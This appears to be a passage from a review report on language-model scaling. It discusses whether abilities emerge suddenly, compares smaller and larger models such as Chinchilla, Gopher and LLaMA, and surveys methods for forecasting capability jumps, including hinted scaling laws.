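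Berti and colleagues reduce the standard to three questions: whether a compact circuit tracks the ability, whether altering the circuit alters the behaviour, and whether a description of the circuit predicts the behaviour without the underlying parameters. Nobody has run any of these tests on most of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list. The Pythia experiments pass the first two for a few simple skills, since 16 heads changed at the time of the jump and transplanting their attention weights produced the ability early. They don't pass the third, because the ability still depended on the rest of the network, which nobody replaced with a simpler description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, likewise concludes that some sharp transitions are more than products of the metric, but leaves open which of them reflect a change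 in internal mechanism.

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík takes the opposite view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). He argues that the abilities of neural networks are genuinely emergent because they belong to the network as a whole, and nobody can in practice work them out from the behaviour of single artificial neurons. He cites, as evidence of these systems' complexity, a finding that changing one starting value by about one part in ten billion can alter the trained network as much as changing all the starting values.

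That sensitivity would help explain why identical training runs end in different groups. It makes individual runs hard to predict, but in the experiments with hundreds of seeds, the proportion of successes could still change smoothly. Havlík's definition also covers abilities that improve steadily, such as recognising cats, one of his main examples. Every language model could therefore meet it even if no ability appeared suddenly or grew faster than the model. Meeting the stricter definition would not show that ability grows faster than size either. A network could reorganise itself completely and gain two points on a benchmark, or gain fifty points by storing more facts in the same way as before.

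## Smaller models that match larger ones

Comparing released models is another way to separate the effect of parameter count from the effects of other changes between 2019 and 2023. Several models caught up with much larger leading ones within three years, which suggests that size does not explain most of the gains.

### Chinchilla and Gopher

The cleanest comparison is between two DeepMind models that took about the same compute to train. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The table gives percentage scores from Hoffmann and colleagues.

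| Benchmark | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench (average of 62 tasks) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE (high-school reading comprehension) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions, five examples) | 63.6 | 73.2 |
| TruthfulQA (ten examples) | 43.7 | 66.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

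Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On TruthfulQA, it scored as well with no examples in the prompt as Gopher did with ten. Wei and colleagues had listed TruthfulQA as an ability that emerged in Gopher at 280 billion parameters, but Chinchilla's 70 billion were evidently enough.

The MMLU scores give an elasticity of −0.09 because Gopher was trained on too little text, not because extra parameters make a model worse. Under the corrected version of DeepMind's formula, Gopher's loss above the floor is about 0.18, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the shortage of text. Chinchilla's is about 0.16. A model of Gopher's size trained on Chinchilla's text would reach about 0.12, but would take four times the compute. Parameters still help when the amount of text is fixed, but the difference in text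 mattered more between these two models.

DeepMind also changed the training algorithm and how it split text into tokens, which particularly helped with mathematics and chemistry. Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on its text-prediction results. These differences seem unlikely to explain gaps of 8 to 11 points on broad tests, but only two training runs at this scale were comparable.

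### LLaMA-13B and GPT-3

Chinchilla shows that DeepMind had divided Gopher's compute badly between model size and training data. LLaMA-13B, which Meta released in February 2023, is more striking because it roughly matched GPT-3 with a thirteenth of the parameters and a quarter of the training compute. Meta trained it on 1 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives 7.8 × 10²² operations, compared with 3.2 × 10²³ for GPT-3.

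Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the smaller LLaMA-13B outscored GPT-3 on five of seven common-sense tests, both parts of a reading test, and MMLU, where it scored 46.9% to GPT-3's 43.9%. GPT-3 was about one point ahead on PIQA, on the science test OpenBookQA, and on MMLU's science and mathematics questions. Most of the margins were small, with the main exception being BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, on which LLaMA-13B led by 78.1% to 60.5%. The GPT-3 scores also came from earlier papers, so it is safer to call the two models about equal than to call LLaMA-13B better.

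DeepMind's corrected formula predicts a lower loss for GPT-3 (0.19 above the floor) than for LLaMA-13B (0.23). Something other than parameter count and the amount of training text probably made up for LLaMA-13B's disadvantage. Meta filtered its web pages for quality, partly with a program trained to recognise the kind of page Wikipedia cites, and adopted several improvements to the network's design from other models.

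The kind of training text matters as well as the amount. Gopher has 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on the same number of tokens, and it scored 60.0% on MMLU. Measured from the 25% expected from guessing, its gain over GPT-3 gives an elasticity of 1.3, which appears more than proportional to size. But Touvron and colleagues suggest that Gopher's lead came from the large number of books in its training text, since the two models were close on many other benchmarks.

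Comparisons within the LLaMA family are fairer because some of the models were trained on the same text. From 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, the MMLU score rose from 35.1% to 46.9%, an elasticity of 0.44, or 1.17 when scores are measured from chance. From 33 billion to 65 billion, it rose from 57.8% to 63.4%, an elasticity of 0.13, or 0.23 from chance. Size helped, but the gains fell well below proportional to size as scores improved.

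### Catching up with GPT-4

GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, lost its lead over much smaller models in less than two years. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 beat the original GPT-4 overall in Epoch AI's comparison, though it has a quarter of GPT-4's estimated active parameters and about 4% of its estimated total.

Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter, far above the usual 20. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes this as using more compute in training so that the model needs less when it is used. Even so, training the model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the estimate for GPT-4.

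### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly small models were catching up. They defined a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters.

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores. Density is the effective count divided by the actual count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

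To estimate effective parameter counts, the team trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula for their loss on benchmark answers, which included reasoning steps written by GPT-4o. Most of the small models could only guess at the questions, so the team used larger models of its own to fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to scores. For each model it assessed, the team then converted the score to a loss and the loss to a parameter count, assuming that the reference model had trained on 1 trillion tokens.

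The team applied the method to 29 open models on five benchmarks covering exam questions, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Meta's first LLaMA models had densities below 0.1, while the best models of 2024, including Google's Gemma-2-9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B, reached about 3. The highest density so far followed

ln(highest density) = 0.0073 × days + constant,

which means it doubled every 95 days (ln 2 / 0.0073), or grew about 14-fold a year.

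The reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on more text counts as denser. Under DeepMind's corrected formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion, so the extra text alone would give it a density of 2.9. Extra text can't explain the whole rise, because the first LLaMA models were also trained on at least 1 trillion tokens and had densities below 0.1. Xiao and colleagues credit most of the gain to larger and better training datasets, while Tsinghua University, in an announcement, also credits network designs and training algorithms.

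The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Three of the five test mathematics or programming, so a model whose developer concentrated on those subjects can get a high density without improving much elsewhere. The reference models were also trained on the same text as MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the densest models in the study. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that other benchmarks or reference models would give a different growth rate.

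Training on material that resembles the test can inflate density further. If a tenfold increase in parameters adds 16 points to a score, a model that gains five points from training on similar questions will appear to be twice its real size, equivalent to about three months of progress under the densing law. The law describes record-setting models, and a model with an inflated score is more likely to set a record. Xiao and colleagues excluded models with separate instruction tuning to limit this problem, but noted that many developers now mix instruction data into the main training text.

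Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for signs that questions from a 2025 mathematics competition had leaked into models' training data. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than their scores on an older mathematics test predicted, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). This is mild evidence against widespread leaks. It does little to rule out training on similar questions, which could raise scores on both tests.

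### A test of stored facts

The densing law might hold for reasoning but not for memory. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. An easy one asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*, and a harder one asks when National Pingtung University of Education was founded. Many of the hardest ask for a little-known computer scientist's field and one of their papers or colleagues.

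Li published the study in April 2026 and later revised it, removing 89 ambiguous questions. The revised version fits a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 15.9 × log₁₀(N) + constant.

Every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy, and the fit is close (R² of 0.91). Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active ones (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), which makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts.

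On this line, the elasticity is 6.9 divided by the score, which gives 0.35 at a score of 20% and 0.10 at 70%. Even on a test designed to depend on size, the score grows much more slowly than the model.

Li then added release dates to the analysis, using 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026. At a fixed size, the estimated gain in accuracy was 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which was not distinguishable from zero. The densing law predicts about 1.3 points a month. Li made similar estimates for other benchmarks, using scores that developers had published.

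| Test | Models | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's factual questions | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

The original study attracted attention mainly for its estimates of the sizes of closed models, which proved unreliable. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), Lawrence Chan and Ben Sturgeon found that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days, and agreed that the method could not yet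 reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

The trend over time stayed flat in all of Chan and Sturgeon's checks, including those that controlled for developer and model family. They object only to Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, which was never meant to cover the recall of obscure facts.

Li dropped questions that a smaller model in a reference set answered correctly and a larger one got wrong. This filter favours questions on which size helps, so it accounts for part of the close fit between size and accuracy. Results on SimpleQA, which was not filtered this way, are similar but cover only ten models.

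Even in the revised version, an estimate of a model's size from its recall score has a 90% error band of about threefold in either direction. GPT-4's score of 68.6% corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 190 billion to 2 trillion. The rumoured 1.8 trillion falls within that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it. Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters and beat GPT-4 overall, scored like a typical model of 250 to 290 billion. That is unusually good for its size, but it still implies that Llama 3.3 recalled fewer obscure facts than GPT-4.

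### Why reasoning may need fewer parameters

Li explains the difference by separating procedures from facts. One method of long addition works for any pair of numbers, so a network that learns it doesn't have to store each sum. Better training may produce a more compact version of the method or help a small network learn it at all.

A model can't work out a founding year this way. Picking one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits of information, however capable the model is. Li cites estimates that a language model stores roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter, so each year takes up about 2.5 to 4.5 parameters, not counting those needed to link the year to its institution. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold at most 1.75 gigabytes of such facts, and a 70-billion-parameter model can hold ten times as much.

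If this is right, the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size, which is one of the better arguments for proportional returns. Test scores grow more slowly because each additional fact is rarer than the last, as in the quantization model.

Storage capacity, however, is only an upper limit on what a model can recall. Chinchilla answered more trivia questions correctly than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, and LLaMA-13B slightly outscored GPT-3 on Natural Questions, another factual test. Recall at a given size therefore improved before 2023. The most likely explanation is that Gopher and GPT-3 were trained on too little text to use their full capacity. Li's data begin in late 2023, when developers were already training much smaller models on trillions of tokens.

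Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast between reasoning and knowledge. Using data from 2022 to 2026, they estimated the score that the top 2% of 13-billion-parameter models could reach. That score rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

Reasoning and factual recall aren't entirely separate. Many reasoning problems require facts, and reasoning can help a model recall them. In Li's tests, letting models reason before answering improved recall in 18 of 30 cases, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points, but it made no difference on the most obscure questions.

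### Faster progress over time

A gain of 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond at a fixed model size adds up to 24 points a year. Progress over time can therefore be fast, or even accelerate, while returns to size stay the same.

Meta's LLaMA models scored higher with further training or with more computation at the time of use, without any added parameters. A brief round of instruction tuning raised the 65-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9%, almost level with the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. On the word problems in GSM8K, the 33-billion-parameter model scored 35.6% with one attempt at each problem and 53.1% when it made 100 attempts and gave the most common answer. The 65-billion-parameter model scored 50.9% with a single attempt.

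Results differ when training compute, rather than model size, is held fixed. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score that models could reach with a given amount of compute in their main training run. On four of six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, estimates from one period still predicted the best scores in the next period well, while the best mathematics scores at a given amount of compute kept rising. Much of the progress at fixed size may therefore have come from spending more compute on each parameter, as Chan and Sturgeon argue in their objection to the densing law. The two GPQA results aren't directly comparable, though, because Li used developers' published scores, while Zhang and colleagues ran standard tests on a much larger collection of open models.

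Commercial growth has accelerated too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tripled in 2024 and was growing 7.5-fold a year by August 2026. Revenue also depends on how quickly customers adopt a product, however. Over the same years, the largest models seem to have grown much more slowly than between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so bigger models are unlikely to explain the acceleration.

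To show that returns to size are rising, researchers would have to compare large and small models from the same period and find that the advantage of size had increased. Zhang and colleagues' estimates allow a rough check. They modelled ln(S / (1 − S)), where S is the best attainable score as a fraction, as a straight line in ln(N) at any given date. If b is the slope of that line,

elasticity = b × (1 − S).

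On MMLU-Pro, the slope rose from 0 to 0.47 over the period, which raised the elasticity for a 13-billion-parameter model from 0 to 0.23. On the mathematics problems, the slope rose from 0.25 to 0.76, but the elasticity fell from 0.24 to 0.05 because small models had nearly reached the maximum score. The advantage of size increased on MMLU-Pro, but because both slopes were below 1, neither score could grow faster than the parameter count.

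## Attempts to predict the jumps in advance

When Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities, they claimed that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. To test this claim, a researcher can fit a curve to the scores of small models, extend it to a larger model, and compare the prediction with that model's actual score. A successful prediction proves more when the curve extends further and when the small models could not yet do any of the task, since predicting from models that score 20% is much easier than predicting from models that score zero.

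### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. In one, made shortly after training began, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very close to the actual loss.

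The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for a short Python function. A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve it. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^−k,

where C is training compute and α and k are constants. This is the same shape as the Stanford team's formula for exact-match accuracy, with compute in place of model size. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The other groups came out almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI gave no numerical errors.

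A thousandfold increase in compute, or about 32 times the parameters if parameters and training text grow in proportion, is a long way to extrapolate an all-or-nothing score. But the fit used only problems that every model in it had solved at least once in many attempts, so it left out the cases where a jump would be hardest to foresee. The average logarithm of the pass rate also differs from the benchmark score. A model that solves one problem 99% of the time and another 1% of the time has an average pass rate of 50%, but its average logarithm is the same as that of a model that solves both about 10% of the time.

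OpenAI also reported an unexpected result on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by what the person knew at the time, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. OpenAI's earlier models had got worse at it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

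### Averages and single tasks

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) back-tested forecasts on 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. It estimated each model's loss from its parameter count and amount of training text, fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to loss, and used the weaker models to predict the stronger ones' scores. Predictions up to ten times the compute ahead had an average error of 6 percentage points for overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks.

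Scores on single tasks were harder to predict than averages. More than half of the BIG-bench tasks had prediction errors below 10%, but some had much larger ones, especially multiple-choice tasks. Averaging smooths out jumps that occur at different model sizes, so a good forecast of the average doesn't show which abilities a new model will have, which was Ganguli and colleagues' main worry. Even for averages, a steep rise was hard to predict from models that all scored poorly.

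Epoch AI forecast that models would pass the human level of 80% on BIG-bench when trained with about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, with a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10²⁶. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would have been a useful early check, but OpenAI didn't report a score because it had discovered that parts of BIG-bench were in the model's training text.

### Forecasts from many public models

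Most developers train only three to five sizes of a model, which is too few to trace a steep curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined 77 public models from 21 families. Some families gain far more from the same compute than others, so the team needed a different measure of scale. They summarised each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks with three numbers, which captured about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly an overall average, rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute within each family. A tenfold increase in compute raised it four times as much in Meta's Llama 2 family as in the older OPT family.

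The team then used these three numbers to fit S-shaped curves predicting performance on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list. For word unscrambling and Persian questions, it fitted the curves to the 47 models that had used no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and predicted the performance of the other 30. For the two arithmetic tasks, it lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that, because too many of the 47 models could already do them almost perfectly. The table compares the root-mean-square errors, in percentage points, with those of curves based on compute alone.

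| Task | Error using compute alone | Error using other benchmark scores | Elasticity at very low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 | 0.87 |
| Persian questions | 14 | 6 | 1.01 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 | 2.4 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 | 0.96 |

The last column was calculated for this report and is not in the paper. For an S-shaped curve, elasticity is again the slope times (1 − score), here divided by ln 10 because compute is on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The curves measure compute by what a Llama 2 model would have needed, and Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so this is also the elasticity with respect to parameters. The score on three-digit subtraction grows faster than model size until it reaches about 58%. Scores on the other three tasks start out growing roughly in proportion to model size or more slowly, and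 their growth slows from there. Subtraction was fairly predictable even though its score outpaced model size for a while, so evidence that a jump can be forecast doesn't count against the claim that it outpaces the model's growth.

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which took more than 400 times as much compute as the original cut-off. They report that the predictions remained accurate. Using data only from weaker models, the same approach predicted GPT-4's and Claude 2's scores on AgentBench, a test of multi-step computer tasks, to within about 1.5 points.

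The same method also worked for chain-of-thought prompting. On the word problems in GSM8K, the fitted curves with and without chain-of-thought cross at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, where both scores are about 2%. Beyond that point, chain-of-thought prompting scores higher, which supports the suspicion that its threshold comes from two smooth curves crossing.

The method needs the target model's scores on other benchmarks, so it works only once that model exists. Forecasting a model's abilities before training would require predicting those scores first, which adds error. The results are good evidence that supposedly emergent abilities improve along with ordinary ones, but weaker evidence that a developer could have predicted them before training.

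### Revealing a jump early by further training

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict a jump from models that still score no better than guessing. They found that with finetuning, or further training on examples of a task, scores start to rise in weaker models than they do with ordinary prompting. With more examples, the rise starts in even weaker models.

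They described the score as flat until the loss falls to a threshold E, and then rising in a straight line:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0).

The threshold depends on the number of training examples, n:

E(n) = k × (ln n)^a + c.

After fitting these constants, they set n to the small number of examples in a normal prompt, which gives a forecast of where the jump will come without finetuning.

The team fitted the formula to saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and tested it on the 7-billion and 13-billion versions. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. The team then dropped the later copies to find out how early it could predict the jump. On MMLU, it could do so from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the threshold. The figure was 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on a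 common-sense test.

A forecast also correctly identified which of two collections of training text would bring the jump on MMLU sooner. But a factor of four is very little for a policymaker who wants years of warning. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's factor of 1,000, which applied only to problems that small models could already sometimes solve.

The team also forecast when performance would start to rise on the APPS programming benchmark, where no Llama 2 model solved more than 0.16% of the problems. They put the start at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but nobody can check this because Meta stopped at 70 billion. In that estimate, the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model differs from that of a 325-billion one by 0.15. By the same conversion, the error of 0.1 in loss that counted as success in the main tests corresponds to roughly a factor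 of three in parameters, although many of the forecasts were much closer than that.

### How wrong options spoil multiple-choice forecasts

Epoch AI found multiple-choice tasks especially hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score followed its training compute.

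On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of them. But a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total for all the options lowered the share of questions with a correlation that high to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered it further.

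Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. It will choose correctly if the other three options get 0.2 each, but not if one of them gets 0.6. A forecaster who knows only that the right answer will reach 0.4 therefore can't tell whether the model will choose it. Across the benchmarks, models that gave the right answer the same probability could differ by several orders of magnitude in the probabilities they gave the wrong answers.

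Averaging over many questions usually removes random variation, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it doesn't reliably do so here, because shifting probability from one wrong option to another can change a score without an opposite change elsewhere to cancel it. Epoch AI's six-point error on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard suggests that broad averages can still be forecast, though this problem limits the forecasts.

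The Brier score did not make prediction easier, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 work on re-scoring by some of the same researchers, because a continuous metric can make a jump look gradual and still be hard to extrapolate. The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they left that for others to try.

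### How often simple forecasts fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues to see how many were predictable, meaning that scores followed a simple curve as the loss fell. Only 18 (39%) were. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

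The result for a task also depended on the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and three behaved differently in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. On a reading test called CoQA, measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training collections seemed to produce the better models.

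A few months later, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reported much better results. At Apple, they ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α,

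after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counted as zero. This is nearly the same formula that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, but applied to the benchmark score itself. They fitted it to models with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted models with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

The average error was 2 percentage points. The error was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, at 5.6. Predicting accuracy directly worked better than predicting loss first and then converting it to accuracy, because errors in the first step carried over into the second. In a separate comparison, the two-step methods had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, against 1.5 for the direct formula. One of the two-step methods still sometimes fitted the small models better.

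The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used a single training recipe and mixture of text. They fitted only models that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too erratic, so they never had to predict when a score would first rise above guessing. Their S-shaped formula can also fit the kind of steep rise that Lourie and colleagues called a "breakthrough" and counted as a failure. Krajewski's twelve benchmarks are standard, whereas Lourie's 46 tasks included some from BIG-bench, where Krajewski and colleagues expect steps and reversals.

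Their forecasts also covered only a 6.7-fold increase in compute, which means 2.6 times the parameters at a fixed ratio of text to parameters. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute. When the team switched to a training collection of ordinary web pages, scores on code and mathematics stayed near zero, so there was no trend to fit. These results suggest that scores on common benchmarks are predictable over small increases in compute once models have started to improve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research on small models, likewise finds that a careful choice of metric removes some but not all of the irregularity.

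Zhang and colleagues predicted the best scores of one period from those of the period before. On the four benchmarks where the predictions held up, the share of new models scoring under the predicted limit was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. But the check covered only levels of compute that the older models had already reached, so it provides little evidence about larger ones.

### Finer measurements of small models

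Two methods from 2026 are meant to detect signs of progress that average loss or test scores would miss. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging the loss over all tokens discards information. They trained a small neural network to predict a language model's future scores from its past scores and the probabilities the model assigned to 256,000 individual tokens.

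Given the first 20% of a training run, the network predicted accuracy over the remaining 80% with an average error of 1.99 percentage points on 66 tasks. A standard S-shaped curve had an error of 3.56 points, even though it used the model's true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates were also quite accurate, since ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. But each forecast followed a single model with a fixed number of parameters, so these results are only indirect evidence that anyone can predict the effect of making a model larger.

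*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) predicts models' performance from their token predictions on expert solutions. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps of a solution. One measure is how often the model's first choice matches the expert's next token, with more weight given to rare tokens. Forecasts based on such measures, made across an 18-fold increase in compute during training, had about half the error of earlier methods. When 18 finished models were ranked on reasoning tests, a combination of the measures had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

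### Hinted scaling laws

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of zero scores most directly. The Stanford team gave models part of the solution so that small models scored above zero, then used these scores to predict how a larger model would perform without help.

The team used three kinds of hint, each with an adjustable strength H. Truncation gives the model the first part of a worked solution, and H is the fraction shown. Masking gives it the whole solution with random words hidden, and H is the fraction left visible. Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. Logit mixing adds H times the teacher's logits to the smaller model's. In all three cases, H = 0 is the original test.

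Accuracy rose smoothly with both hint strength and training compute. The team described it with one formula:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, or of parameter count for families without compute figures. F is the floor score before scores begin to rise, and A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped curve. The sum inside σ makes hints and compute interchangeable, so increasing H by 1 has the same effect as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in compute.

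The table shows an invented case in which the floor is zero, β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6, so a complete hint has the same effect as three tenfold increases.

| Training compute | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 10²¹ | 0.7% | 12% | 73% |
| 10²² | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 10²³ | 27% | 88% | 99% |

Without hints, the two smallest models score so close to zero that a few lucky answers could completely change the apparent trend. With hints, their scores range from 2% to 73%. Comparing the two models at the same hint strength shows how much ten times the compute raises the score, and comparing one model at different strengths shows how much stronger hints raise it. The forecaster can then set the hint strength, H, to 0 and calculate the largest model's score.

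The main test used Delphi, a family of open models built to study scale, with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. On GSM8K, every model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2% without help, while the largest, trained with 10²³, scored 25.9%. Logit mixing predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations. A standard S-shaped curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

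This forecast extrapolates a thousandfold, as far as OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, but from models that had barely begun to solve the problems. It is the strongest evidence so far that researchers can predict a jump using only models that precede it. The forecast also held up fairly well when the team changed which models it used, with an average error of 3.3 points and a maximum of 6.6 across nine choices.

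Those results relied on training most model sizes three times with different random seeds and averaging the scores. With one run per size, the average error rose to 10.2 points. Random variation between training runs can therefore make a forecast less accurate, just as it can create an apparent jump, and reducing it takes more compute.

van Adrichem and colleagues also tried truncation and masking on Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma models, using competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Over all the families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The average of the two methods beat the standard curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. In one, the standard curve predicted a score close to 100% for a model that actually scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

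A curve fitted to a few near-zero scores is a weak baseline, since almost any steep curve fits them. But hints also gave better forecasts than giving models many attempts at each problem or giving them the right answer some of the time. The averaged forecast succeeded partly by luck. On Delphi, masking predicted scores well below the true ones and truncation predicted scores well above them when the target was more than ten times larger, so the two errors partly cancelled.

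All the tests were retrospective. The main comparison left out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, so it doesn't show how often the method would predict a jump that doesn't happen. Delphi was the only family built as a controlled series of sizes, so some of the errors for other families may come from differences in how the developers trained their models.

The larger limitation is that someone has to supply the answers. Truncation and masking need a correct worked solution to every problem. Logit mixing needs a suitable teacher model that divides text into tokens the same way as the model being tested, and in the Delphi test the teacher also had the solution in its prompt. When the team used Qwen and Gemma models as teachers for smaller models in the same families, the forecasts were poor. The researchers expect suitable benchmarks to become harder to build as models improve,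 because each needs problems that models can't yet solve but that already have checked, readable solutions.

A developer could use finetuning or expert-solution methods to estimate when a model will pass a particular hacking test, but only after someone has thought of the test, written it and usually solved it. These methods therefore can't be used to predict an ability that nobody thought to test.
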